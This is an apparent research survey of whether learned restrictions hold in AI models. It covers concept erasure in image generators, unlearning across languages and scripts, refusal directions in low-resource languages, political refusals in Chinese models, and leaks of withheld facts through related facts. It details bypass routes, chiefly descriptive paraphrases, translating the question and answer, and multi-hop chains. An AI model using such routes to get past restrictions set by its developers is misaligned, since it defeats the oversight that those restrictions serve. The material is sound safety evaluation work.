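Restrictions in an image generator's weights usually come from concept erasure. Tests show that erased images return when a prompt describes them instead of naming them. Erasure often makes descriptions less likely to produce the target, but it has a much larger effect on prompts that name it.

### Five ways to ask for a cat

Most of the figures here come from EMMA, the benchmark that supplied the earlier example of the loyal companion with a wagging tail. Wei and colleagues chose 206 things to erase: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 logos and 7 categories of unsafe images.

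The study tested five erasure methods. ESD, UCE and MACE redirect the target's name to something else. If the target is a cat, CA fine-tunes the generator to treat "cat" much like "animal", and FMN fine-tunes it to give "cat" almost no attention. FMN was tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the others on Stable Diffusion 1.4, both open image generators from 2022.

The prompts came in five kinds, with 30 pictures for each prompt:

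- the name ("an image of a cat")
- the name with another word stuck to the front ("cutecat")
- synonyms and nicknames ("kitten")
- one-sentence descriptions
- long descriptions

ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions of each target to use as prompts. It also wrote ten synonyms for each target, except celebrities and art styles, because proper names rarely have synonyms.

A classifier then looked for the target in every picture. The erasing score is the percentage of pictures in which it didn't find the target, so higher is better. These are the averages for everyday objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

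| Generator | Name | Prefix | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.7 | 23.9 | 40.9 | 29.3 | 23.2 |
| CA | 16.5 | 26.9 | 40.6 | 25.7 | 21.2 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 86.8 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 73.8 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 97.8 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 70.5 |

MACE erased objects almost perfectly when prompts named them, but about three in ten pictures from long descriptions still contained the object. CA and FMN hardly erased objects at all, even when prompts named them.

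The descriptions seem fair for objects. Four native English speakers matched a sample of 94 descriptions to one of five options each, and they got every object and logo right. They were right for 93% of the celebrities and 80% of the art styles. (Picking from five options is easier than naming the target unaided, so these figures are somewhat generous.)

### Why the raw scores mislead

The unmodified generator in the top row has no restriction, but it still fails to draw the object in 23.2% of pictures from long descriptions, and these failures are counted as erasures.

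Residual access corrects for this. Wei and colleagues don't report it, but we can calculate it from their scores, with a reference of zero. Subtracting each score from 100 gives the share of pictures that contain the target. For MACE on objects:

R(name) = (100 − 98.6) / (100 − 5.7) = 1.4 / 94.3 = 0.015

R(long description) = (100 − 70.5) / (100 − 23.2) = 29.5 / 76.8 = 0.38

MACE therefore left 1.5% of the access by name and 38% of the access by long description. The same calculation for the three methods that redirect the name gives:

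| Target | Method | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ESD | 11% | 30% | 46% | 50% |
| Objects | UCE | 18% | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| Objects | MACE | 1.5% | 16% | 33% | 38% |
| Art styles | ESD | 3% | – | 35% | 41% |
| Art styles | UCE | 7% | – | 45% | 55% |
| Art styles | MACE | 5% | – | 62% | 63% |
| Logos | ESD | 23% | 47% | 74% | 68% |
| Logos | UCE | 15% | 36% | 69% | 73% |
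| Logos | MACE | 24% | 38% | 66% | 66% |

The correction matters most for art styles. When prompts named the style, the unmodified generator produced it in 67.8% of pictures, and MACE cut that to 3.6%. With long descriptions, MACE cut the rate from 10.9% to 6.9%. MACE's raw scores are close, at 96.4 by name and 93.1 under long descriptions, partly because the unmodified generator rarely produced the right style from long descriptions.

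In every row, descriptions leave more access than the name does. MACE's results for objects fit the first view especially well because access rises steadily from name to synonym to description. But even long descriptions lost about 60% of their access, so the edit affected more than the name, roughly as expected from the algebra for UCE.

UCE's results varied less from route to route. It left 18% of the access to objects by name and about a third by every other route except prefixes. One possible reason is that it worked well on some objects and poorly on others, whatever the wording, but the averages can't show whether it did.

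### When the original rarely draws the target

The unmodified generator drew the right celebrity in 89.7% of pictures when the prompt gave the name, but in only 4.0% when it gave a short description. Restricted models therefore get high raw scores on descriptions whether or not the restriction has any effect there.

The descriptions are probably part of the reason. Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write them using "distinctive traits, career highlights, or cultural impact". The long description of the comedian Aziz Ansari covers his jokes and how he listens in conversation. A person may well recognize him from that, but it gives an image generator very little information about his face.

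After erasure with CA, the generator produced the right celebrity in 9.3% of pictures from short descriptions, up from 4.0% before erasure, so residual access is over 230%. The increase may come from settings that produce more recognizable faces, as erasure is unlikely to have taught the generator to recognize celebrities. CA's pictures came from a longer denoising process, and CA also drew *other* celebrities correctly more often than the unmodified generator did (89.6% against 78.7%).

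False positives are another problem when the original rate is low. Suppose the classifier reports the target in 2% of pictures that don't contain it. The reference should then be 2% instead of zero. For MACE, this gives:

| Target and prompt | Target found, original | Target found, MACE | Residual access, reference 0% | Residual access, reference 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, long description | 76.8% | 29.5% | 38% | 37% |
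| Art styles, long description | 10.9% | 6.9% | 63% | 55% |
| Celebrities, short description | 4.0% | 2.1% | 53% | 5% |

The result for objects hardly changes, but the result for celebrities falls from about half to almost zero. The object figures are therefore fairly reliable, the style and logo figures are rough, and the figures for described celebrities are almost uninformative.

Missed targets distort the ratio less. If the classifier misses a fifth of the dogs from both generators, both rates fall by a fifth and the ratio stays the same. This assumes the classifier works equally well on both sets of pictures, and there is some reason to doubt that. Wei and colleagues compared its labels with human labels. The overlap was 0.97 for pictures from the unmodified generator and averaged 0.68 for pictures from generators with one of four objects erased.

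That drop may overstate the problem. The unmodified generator's pictures came only from named prompts, while the erased generators' pictures also came from descriptions. The labels also covered everything in the picture, so many of the errors may have been unrelated to the target.

### Damage to similar things

Wei and colleagues also checked whether each generator could still draw things that nobody had erased. They used random objects as well as the five objects that ChatGPT judged most similar to the target. The first two columns of figures show how often the generator drew the requested object:

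| Generator | Random objects | Similar objects | Residual access to target, long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.4% | 94.5% | 100% |
| ESD | 87.8% | 74.6% | 50% |
| UCE | 93.4% | 86.0% | 34% |
| MACE | 91.6% | 79.4% | 38% |

MACE's retention falls from 91.6% for random objects to 79.4% for those similar to the erased one. For example, after erasing "bicycle", the methods had trouble generating motorbikes. After erasing "apple", ESD, UCE and MACE tended to produce an orange-coloured picture without the fruit's features when prompted for an orange.

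On objects, UCE was the best of the three methods both at blocking access through long descriptions and at avoiding damage to similar objects, while ESD was the worst at both. These results show no trade-off between suppressing descriptions of an erased object and preserving similar ones.

The choice of replacement may be part of the explanation. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased the same concepts several times with different replacements. With every replacement, the damage fell mainly on closely related concepts. It was smallest when the replacement was closely related to the erased concept, such as one breed of spaniel for another, and blank text caused about as much damage as an unrelated word. In EMMA, UCE redirected "cat" to "animal", while ESD used a blank and MACE used "sky", so UCE had the most closely related replacement.

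Bui and colleagues also found that the generator got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which it already drew unreliably, no matter what they erased. A test of specificity therefore needs neighbouring concepts that the original generator draws well. Otherwise, researchers may attribute a general weakness to the particular erasure.

The trade-off does appear for art styles. Long descriptions gave the least access to erased styles after ESD (41%), but the model's success at imitating similar artists fell from 68.7% to 20.0%. After MACE, access was 63% and success with similar artists was 58.1%. UCE was in between on both measures. Much of ESD's apparent success on described styles may therefore come from a general loss of the ability to imitate painters. After Claude Monet's style was erased with most of the methods, the model also failed to imitate his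 fellow Impressionist Camille Pissarro.

### Starry nights and sleek jetliners

Some prompts can bring back an erased concept without naming or describing it. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) reports a test in which "Van Gogh style" was erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a method called SPM. The prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in Van Gogh's style. *The Starry Night* is one of his best-known paintings, so the generator had presumably learned to connect those words with his style separately from his name.

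This isn't obviously a failure. Someone who wants the artist's style gone would surely think it is, but a user might only have wanted a painting of the night sky. Descriptions of objects can be ambiguous too. When Fuchi and Takagi asked the unmodified generator for a musician in front of "a landmark of Paris", both the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe appeared.

The paper tests 11 erasure methods on 18 targets, so its evidence goes beyond one picture of a starry night, which would prove little by itself. GPT-4o writes an indirect prompt that avoids the target's name, and the unmodified generator draws it. If the target doesn't appear, GPT-4o tries again, up to five times. This is a good way to avoid EMMA's problem with celebrities, where the unmodified generator usually failed too.

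Each erased generator then generates a picture from the same prompt. The picture scores zero if it still contains the target, and otherwise is scored on its similarity to the original generator's picture. For art styles, ten of the 11 methods averaged between 0.18 and 0.42. The other, SDD, reached 0.58 but badly damaged unrelated pictures. All 11 scored above 0.92 when prompts named the style, though on a related measure that compares captions of the pictures.

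A picture loses points just for looking different, so the scores for unnamed prompts aren't leak rates. But the methods averaged between 0.48 and 0.75 on celebrities, so a score near 0.2 probably means the style appeared in most pictures. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that many methods are vulnerable to paraphrases of a style.

Erasure seemed to hold up better for celebrities, which would be useful to know because EMMA doesn't cover this. However, the prompts for three of the four celebrities came from an existing collection instead of the search, so we don't know how reliably they produced the right person before erasure.

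Erased images generally return less often through synonyms than through descriptions. In EMMA, 16% of the access to objects through synonyms remained after MACE, about half as much as through short descriptions. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports a similar test on ten kinds of object, with prompts such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for an airplane. The target still appeared in 13.8% of pictures after MACE and 10.0% after a newer method, Receler.

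The paper's own method reduced this to 2.0%. It isn't a learned restriction, because it edits the embedding of the whole prompt before image generation starts. SHIFT, which worked on Snoopy's aliases, isn't a learned restriction either, so neither result shows that editing the weights can work as well.

### Erasure methods from 2026

Several newer methods try to cover more than the name. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, built one called PARSE that looks for the other words that lead to a target:

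1. For every entry in the text encoder's vocabulary, PARSE measures how that word changes the generator's noise predictions, and ranks the words by how closely their effect matches the target's.
2. It checks pictures made from the top-ranked words and keeps only the words whose pictures consistently show the target. For "apple", this drops "fruit".
3. It removes the directions for those words from the values in the cross-attention layers, after first taking out any part that they share with words the generator should keep.

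This method is designed to address the problem with erasing only a name, but it still works one vocabulary entry at a time. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit it on concepts that depend on several words or on context. A long description of Mario is one such case, because "moustache", "cap" and "overalls" don't individually produce him.

When prompts named garbage trucks, PARSE cut detections of them from 96.2% to zero, and the generator could still draw a tow truck. Saha and colleagues also compared 15 methods on several tests, including paraphrases and neighbouring concepts. They describe ESD, UCE, Receler and another method, RECE, as broadly vulnerable, which is consistent with the weakness EMMA found in ESD and UCE.

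In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) varied the training prompts, as the third view recommends. Their method, TICoE, uses GPT-5 to write variations on the target, then trains against random mixtures of the variations' embeddings, with reference pictures as a further guide. It preserved other concepts much better than the older methods did. After TICoE erased "tench", a kind of fish, the generator still drew goldfish 96% of the time, compared with 98% before erasure and 60% after UCE.

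The sample variations for "church" are "Christian church", "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". All of them contain the word "church", so they may not help with a request that describes a church without naming it, such as one for a stone building with a steeple and stained-glass windows.

Tests can have the same problem, covering many scenes but only one way of referring to the target. *Obliviate* (2026), which erases concepts from generators that produce images piece by piece, added 500 prompts to an existing test for the Coca-Cola logo. The ten examples put the logo on objects such as a billboard, a pillow, a hoodie and a balloon, but all include the words "Coca-Cola".

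Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, represent a concept by several clusters of examples. When a request arrives, their method compares the whole prompt with each cluster and uses the closest one as a negative prompt, without relying on the concept's name. On 4,703 prompts from users, the share of images flagged as unsuitable fell from 35.6% to 5.2%, compared with 12.2% for ESD. This result is encouraging, but it concerns broad categories of unsafe images. Like other negative prompts, the method also leaves the model's weights unchanged.

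*CleanVideo* (2026), a method for video generators, explicitly treats some descriptions as references to a style. Its instructions change "Night sky with swirling stars and bold impasto" to "Night sky with clear stars, photorealistic". This would keep a description of *The Starry Night* from reproducing its style, but the instructions also call for removing all descriptions of technique, including brushstrokes and palette knives, so a user who wanted thick paint without imitating any particular artist would lose it too.

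Most of these results, including EMMA's, come from old versions of Stable Diffusion and may not carry over to newer generators. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested erasure on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. Across six targets, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style, the unmodified generator failed to show the target in 31.4% of pictures. After erasure with an adapted version of UCE, it failed in only 35.1%, so it still showed the target about 95% as often as before.

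Their own method, CeFlune, raised it to 96.8%. The method first finds the parts of the network that behave differently when the prompt mentions the target, then retrains only those parts. CeFlune also reached 93.2% on FLUX, another newer generator, but only 74.6% on Stable Diffusion XL. When CeFlune erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4, five other artists' styles were missing in 22.8% of pictures, up from 6.2%, while unrelated objects were almost unaffected.

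Studies disagree about how well UCE erases art styles, even on the same old generator. In EMMA, UCE suppressed the style in 95.3% of pictures when the prompt named the artist. But Saha and colleagues found Van Gogh's style in 65.0% of pictures after UCE, and the CeFlune study found it in 56.5%. Van Gogh may be harder to erase than the average artist among EMMA's 40. The results also depend on the rule for counting a style as present. The CeFlune study counted Van Gogh's whenever he was among the classifier's top ten predictions.

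CeFlune shows that erasure can work on newer generators, but its tests don't separate prompts that name the target from prompts that only describe it. Its 93.2% figure on FLUX therefore doesn't show how often FLUX would still draw a parachute when asked for a person floating down to earth under a large canopy of fabric.

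## Does a restriction learned in one language hold in others?

Translating a request changes its words but keeps its meaning, so it is a good test of whether a restriction depends on the words or the meaning. Models often still reveal unlearned facts when asked in another language, especially if they originally learned those facts in several languages. Refusals seem to carry over better, at least between languages the model handles well.

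### Changing the language of the question and of the answer

The largest experiment is by Skow and colleagues, who supplied the formula for residual access. It covers 174 combinations of language and script, three small open models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) and three unlearning methods. The researchers taught each model facts, mainly about invented authors, in one language, then made it unlearn some of them in the same language. They repeated this for 27 languages, each with its own reference model.

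Someone who can't get a fact in English could ask in Swahili for an answer in English, or ask in Swahili for an answer in Swahili. Skow and colleagues tested these separately, using the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Removal is one minus residual access:

removal = (original − restricted) / (original − reference)

They stopped each method once it had removed about 95% of the access in the training language, so the methods start out roughly equal. These are the averages:

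| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, same language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal, only the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal, question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

Changing only the question's language restored fairly little access to the restricted content. Changing the answer's language as well restored much more after SimNPO and RMU. After RMU, access in the language where the restriction held least averaged three quarters of its original level.

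GradDiff's 110.5% means that the unlearned model gave the correct answers less probability than a reference model that had never learned them. For example, if the original model gives an answer a probability of 0.30, the reference model 0.10 and the unlearned model 0.08, removal is 0.22/0.20, or 110%. This isn't better than 100%, because the aim was to match the reference model, and the method may have damaged the model's general ability to answer in that language. The 110.5% is also an average, and GradDiff still left about a quarter of the access in the worst language.

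The removal figures are less reliable when both the question and the answer are translated, because there was less to remove. Learning the facts raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were (0.03 on Llama). When the original and reference models' probabilities differ by only 0.05, a change of 0.005 in the restricted model's probability changes the removal figure by ten percentage points.

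The leaks also occurred in languages with plenty of training data. In 27 of 70 models unlearned with RMU, the targeted knowledge remained most accessible in Russian, and in 10 it remained most accessible in English.

### Wording or meaning?

The Hindi experiment mentioned earlier changed the script without changing the language. The model unlearned facts from questions in Roman letters, with the answers in native script throughout. One question asked which genre an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, mainly writes in. The likelihood of the right answer changed as follows:

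| Script of the question | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Roman letters | 0.538 | below 0.001 |
| Native Hindi script | 0.984 | 0.955 |

The model almost completely lost the answer in Roman letters but kept it in native script. With a reference of zero, residual access is below 0.002 in Roman letters and is 0.97 in native script. The true reference is probably higher because a genre is easy to guess, but even a reference of 0.5 would lower the native-script figure only to 0.94.

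A comparison on 318 facts confirms this pattern. Unlearning lowered the answer's likelihood much more when the test question used the same script as the training questions. The extra reduction was a factor of about 420 for SimNPO and 3,900 for RMU.

Skow and colleagues infer that the methods "suppress syntactic routes rather than semantic pathways". They seem right about semantics in the Hindi case, because a method that had erased the meaning would have worked in both scripts. But "syntactic" is an odd word, because the two Hindi questions have the same words and grammar and differ only in script, so a restriction on syntax should have carried over.

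Their evidence from paraphrases is weaker. They rewrote the English questions in up to 25 ways, such as changing a modal verb or reordering the clauses, with one version left unchanged as a control. They then compared pairs of versions to see which led the model to assign the right answer a higher likelihood. After unlearning with SimNPO, questions with a changed modal verb had the highest win rate, at 67.6%, but they had won 77.7% of comparisons before unlearning, so unlearning reduced an advantage they already had. Some other kinds of rewriting won more often after unlearning, but none by more than about seven percentage points.

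An example about an author born in Baku has the same problem. After unlearning, the right name had a likelihood of 0.827 with the prompt "Tell me the full name of the author" and 0.621 with "What is the full name of the author". Without the figures from before unlearning, we can't tell whether the restriction affected the two prompts differently or whether the first was always more likely to produce the name. Both figures are high, which matters because both prompts identify the author by birthplace and date of birth, without the name.

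The main objection to the inference comes from the table of methods above. Unlearning removed at least 91% of the access on average when the question was in another language but the answer stayed in the original one. If unlearning only suppressed particular wordings, those questions should have worked nearly as well as before.

It isn't clear how this fits with the Hindi result, where the answer also stayed the same. One possible reason for the difference is the spelling of the name. Of the 174 combinations, 121 use the Latin alphabet, and a translation between two such languages usually leaves an author's name unchanged. In the Hindi experiment, "Kālkidān Aberā" became "काल्किदान अबेरा", and no other word kept its spelling either. The training also differed, as the Hindi runs stopped after 100 updates regardless of how much the model had forgotten. With longer training, the forgetting might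 have spread further.

### Facts that a model learned in several languages

In the experiments so far, each model had learned the facts in one language. Its access in other languages must have come from there, and it makes sense that unlearning at the source also reduced access elsewhere. Languages that gained the most from the learning did tend to lose the most in the unlearning. (Part of that is arithmetic, because the trained model's score enters both the gain and the loss.)

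Real facts are usually different. A large model has read about the Eiffel Tower in dozens of languages. Skow and colleagues came closer to this case by teaching models the same facts in six languages and unlearning them in one, two or three with SimNPO. Averaging their results over the three models and every choice of languages gives the residual access in the languages left out:

| The six languages | Unlearned in one | Unlearned in two | Unlearned in three |
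|---|---|---|---|
| English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Chinese | 82% | 62% | 42% |
| English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish, Vietnamese | 78% | 47% | 25% |
| English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali, Swahili | 86% | 67% | 41% |

When a model had learned facts in only one language, unlearning them with SimNPO left about 18% of its access to them in other languages. When it had learned them in six languages, unlearning them in only one left about 82% of its access in the others. The two figures cover different languages, so the exact difference means little, but it is too large to ignore. A model that learned a fact separately in each language seems to have separate ways of recalling it, and suppressing one does little to the others.

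The second row counts against the view that restrictions are tied to names. All six languages use the Latin alphabet, so an author's name would normally be the same in each, yet 78% of the access survived unlearning in one of them. Sharing an alphabet seems to help, particularly once training covers two or three languages, but it is clearly not enough.

The obvious remedy is to unlearn in every language. Skow and colleagues tried this on the same nine models, which wrote their own answers to questions about the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The share of answers that fully revealed those facts was 55% after unlearning in English alone and 14% after unlearning in all six languages, but the share of gibberish rose from 3% to 17%. Both methods did almost the same damage to facts the models should have kept, so the main drawbacks of using all six languages seem to be gibberish and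 the work of translating every request.

### Choosing the languages with COVER

If a developer can afford to unlearn in only three languages out of six, which three should they be? Skow and colleagues built a method called COVER to choose them without needing the facts to be forgotten in all six languages. It relies on harmless facts that the model should keep:

1. COVER runs the original model on translations of these facts and records its activations at the end of each prompt.
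2. For each pair of languages, it measures how similar a fact's activations are to those of its own translation. It then subtracts the similarity to the closest *wrong* fact in the other language.
3. It gives each left-out language the score of the best match among the chosen languages.
4. It summarizes the scores for every possible set of three, and picks the set that looks best according to a formula fitted to 180 results from earlier unlearning runs.

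In symbols, the margin for fact i between a training language s and a left-out language t is

δ(i) = a(i, i) − max over j ≠ i of a(i, j)

where a(i, j) is the average cosine similarity between fact i in s and fact j in t. The subtraction matters because a model might have similar activations for everything in Hindi. High similarity between a fact and its Hindi translation would then say little about whether the model connects the two.

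On two new sets of facts, COVER reduced mean residual access in the left-out languages by 7.8–27.3% relative to uniform selection (the average over all 20 possible sets of three languages). The largest reduction was from 39.2% to 28.5%, and the smallest, on Llama, was from 48.7% to 44.9%, so a good deal of access remained. That smallest reduction also varied between runs by more than its own size.

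The fitted formula in step 4 may add little, since a simple average of the scores from step 3 picked the same languages on Aya and Qwen. The formula did help on a separate set of documents, where COVER cut residual access by 21.3%, compared with 3.9% for the simple average. On real news articles with human translations, COVER's gains were only 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen, and they were smaller for passages from the middle of an article.

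The three best individual languages don't necessarily form the best combination. In the first set of six languages, Japanese was the worst single language to unlearn in for all three models, but COVER included it every time. When the models wrote their own answers, COVER's choices led to fewer full leaks than the three best individual languages on Aya and Llama, and tied with them on Qwen. Unlearning in Japanese presumably prevents some leaks that unlearning in Spanish or English doesn't.

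COVER gives the second view some support. It predicts where forgetting will spread by measuring how closely the model's internal representations match across languages, without using the wording of the facts to be forgotten. Its modest gains suggest that these matches explain only part of the spread.

### How far refusals carry over

Refusal training doesn't have to remove anything, and the mechanism for declining requests seems to be largely shared between languages. Wang et al. looked for the refusal direction, which separates declined requests from answered ones, in 14 languages. The directions found in English, German, Chinese and Thai affected refusals in all the other languages where the model reliably declined harmful requests, and directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

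Researchers found that outside English, the models' activations often didn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones very well. This suggests that when a model fails to refuse a harmful request in another language, it often hasn't recognized the request as harmful.

Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba clearly has few resources for training language models, and refusals in Yoruba were unreliable. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the analysis on one open model, Qwen2.5 14B. The model refused 95% of harmful requests in English and 75% in Belarusian, but only 12% in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik.

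The English and Belarusian directions affected refusals in all three added languages, though the Belarusian one did so only weakly in Bashkir. The directions from Bashkir and Tajik had no such effect even in their own languages, and Ivanova concludes that they don't reliably affect refusals in any language. Her figures for Tajik are less clear-cut, since removing the Tajik direction eliminated about 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% of those in English.

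The directions may be weak because the model hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in languages such as Bashkir. The two averages behind a direction would then be nearly the same, and their difference would be mostly noise. Ivanova did find the clearest separation in English, less in Belarusian and very little in Tajik or Bashkir. She also found signs that the signal for Bashkir sits in later layers than the layer she used for English, so a direction taken from those later layers might have worked better.

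When she *added* the English refusal direction, refusals of harmful requests rose from 12% to 59% in Bashkir and from 8% to 57% in Tajik. The model can therefore decline in these languages at least some of the time. But adding a refusal direction also tends to make models decline ordinary requests, so these results don't show whether the model can distinguish requests it should decline from those it shouldn't.

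Researchers disagree about where the failure occurs. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* attributes it to how models act on a request rather than how they represent it. Ivanova's results suggest the opposite, but they come from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked. A bad translation can make a harmful request look harmless, so a model that answers it may not have failed to recognize harm.

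### Political questions in Chinese and English

Commercial models from China are a natural case to study, because Chinese regulations require companies to restrict some political content, and people ask these models the same questions in Chinese and in English. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, with up to 100 separate conversations per model. In Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while the five from elsewhere refused less than 3%.

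Refusals were more common in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The restriction therefore largely held across languages. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that regulation caused the restriction. Most of the models also date from 2023.

The requests compared across languages weren't all identical, because translation sometimes changed the name. In Pan and Xu's published list of questions, one question asks about the "Republic of China" in Chinese and "Taiwan" in English. Another asks about the "three years of difficulty" in Chinese and the "Great Chinese Famine" in English. If a restriction depends on names, some of the difference between the languages could be due to the different names.

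Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a newer experiment with more closely matched requests. They gave current Chinese models requests that differed in whether they concerned China and whether they asked for help organizing people. Asking for organizing help raised the refusal rate by nearly the same amount in both languages, 27.1 points in English and 29.2 in Chinese. Setting a request in China raised it by 62 points in English but only about 20 in Chinese.

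Answers also deflected more often in Chinese (23%) than in English (2%), for example by pointing the user to official channels. A test that counted only outright refusals would miss most of this difference. Counting deflections as refusals made the effect of a Chinese setting larger in Chinese, though still smaller than in English. The effect could be smaller because the restriction is weaker or because there were more refusals about other countries.

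A model can also restrict similar shares of responses in two languages but differ in which topics it restricts. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek flagged 2.5% of responses in English and 2.7% in Chinese, in a test based on Wikipedia articles. It refused topics such as freedom of speech in China more often in English, and topics such as the persecution of intellectuals more often in Chinese.

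A model's strictest behaviour does not always appear in its company's home language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with questions about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Two Russian models refused often in Russian, but the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic. Some of the refusals only stated that the model had no information about the person.

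Not all of these restrictions are in the weights. Noels and colleagues separated refusals written by the model from error messages and stock texts, which probably come from filters. The Russian models used stock texts. The evidence for a learned restriction is better for DeepSeek's R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the restriction persisted across languages and passed to models trained on R1's outputs, which a filter around R1 could not explain by itself.

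Some differences between languages may not come from a deliberate restriction of the model. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) found signs of bias from training on censored text in every model they tested. An earlier study cited by Noels and colleagues found that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not when prompted in Traditional Chinese. This resembles the Hindi result but probably has a different cause. Text in the two Chinese scripts mostly comes from places with different laws, so the model may have learned different things from each.

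### Do forgetting and refusing differ?

A restriction learned in one language probably holds in others. A refusal can use internal mechanisms that the languages already share, as long as the model recognizes the request. Unlearning, by contrast, has to weaken every way the model can retrieve a fact, and a model that learned the fact in six languages seems to have several.

The evidence for this doesn't come from a fair comparison, though. Skow and colleagues knew which languages they had used for unlearning, whereas a Chinese company may well have trained its model to refuse in both Chinese and English. They also measured the probability of the correct answer, while the political studies looked at what the models wrote. A model that declines in every language might still give the withheld answer a high probability. A better test would train two copies of one model using only Hindi questions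 about the same invented authors, one to refuse and the other to forget, and score both copies the same way.

Each of the four views explains some of the results. The view that restrictions are tied to the name explains the Hindi result, because the name's characters changed. It is less able to explain the results in the six languages that share an alphabet. The view that restrictions act on the concept explains why refusals carry over between well-trained languages but fail in Bashkir, and why COVER works at all. But the model recognized Kalkidan Abera well in both scripts, and the restriction held in only one, so SimNPO and RMU evidently don't act on whatever the two scripts have in common.

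The third view, that a restriction extends about as far as its training examples, fits the six-language results best. Residual access fell steadily as the training covered more languages, and it was highest in the languages left out. This view could also explain why political refusals survive translation, if their training included both languages. It doesn't explain why unlearning in one language removed so much in other languages when the model had learned the facts only in the first.

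For the fourth view, the difference between translating the question and translating the answer matters most. A check on the output doesn't depend on the language of the question, but it has to work in every language the model can answer in. A filter that searches for the word "goblin" will miss "duende" in a Spanish answer.

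## Can a withheld fact be reached through related facts?

Suppose a model has learned about Odile Marren, the invented author from earlier, and a developer then makes it forget that she was born in Bergen. The model no longer answers "Where was Odile Marren born?" A user then asks which currency shops use in Marren's birthplace, and the model answers "Norwegian kroner". The model reached this answer through Bergen, although neither it nor the user mentioned the city.

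The model could have got there by any of three routes:

1. The fact is still stored. The model won't state the birthplace, but it can still use it as a step towards another answer.
2. The fact is gone, but other facts imply it. The model still knows that Marren has a twin brother, Anton, and that Anton was born in Bergen.
3. No document ever stated the fact, but scattered hints gave it away. One interview mentions the seven mountains around Marren's childhood home, another the constant rain, and a third the seven-hour train ride to Oslo.

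### When the fact is still stored

A model that chains facts together in written reasoning will usually write "Bergen" along the way, which gives a restriction another chance to apply. Chaining facts without writing out the steps is harder. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for the older Claude Opus 4.

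Where the facts come from also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. Marren's birthplace is invented and Norway's currency is real, so her case is the kind that can leak. A test that uses only invented facts might miss such leaks.

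The most varied test of chained questions comes from Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. They built questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books, and applied six unlearning methods to three open models. Besides one-step questions, they used six kinds that require some reasoning. Their measure, forget quality, is one minus residual access, calculated from accuracy with a reference of zero. Averaging their results over all 18 combinations of model and method gives:

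| Kind of question | What the model has to do | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | Recall the fact | 44% |
| Chain | Follow one fact to the next | 43% |
| Alias | Apply the fact to another name for the same thing | 47% |
| Shared property | Say what two things have in common | 53% |
| Elimination | Rule out the alternatives | 39% |
| Rule | Apply a general rule to a case | 36% |
| Negation | Reason back from a consequence that fails | 34% |

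Plain chains, like the currency question, leaked about as much as one-step questions, and the models forgot the chains better in 8 of the 18 combinations. Leaks were more common with elimination, rules and negation, but this depended on the method. Three methods that push the model's weights away from the withheld answers had an average forget quality of 52% on one-step questions and 23% on elimination. Two methods that concentrate on selected words did well on elimination (61%) but badly on negation (10%). A developer who tests only one kind of question could easily choose the wrong method.

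Some of these apparent leaks may instead reflect the model's ability to reason. In one published negation question, the premises are that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't learn it, and the model has to work out what follows. A model that had forgotten everything about Dumbledore could still answer correctly by logic. One method even made Llama 3.1 8B about 55% more accurate on rule questions. That is possible only if the original model got fewer than 65% of them right, so the score partly reflects how well the model reasons.

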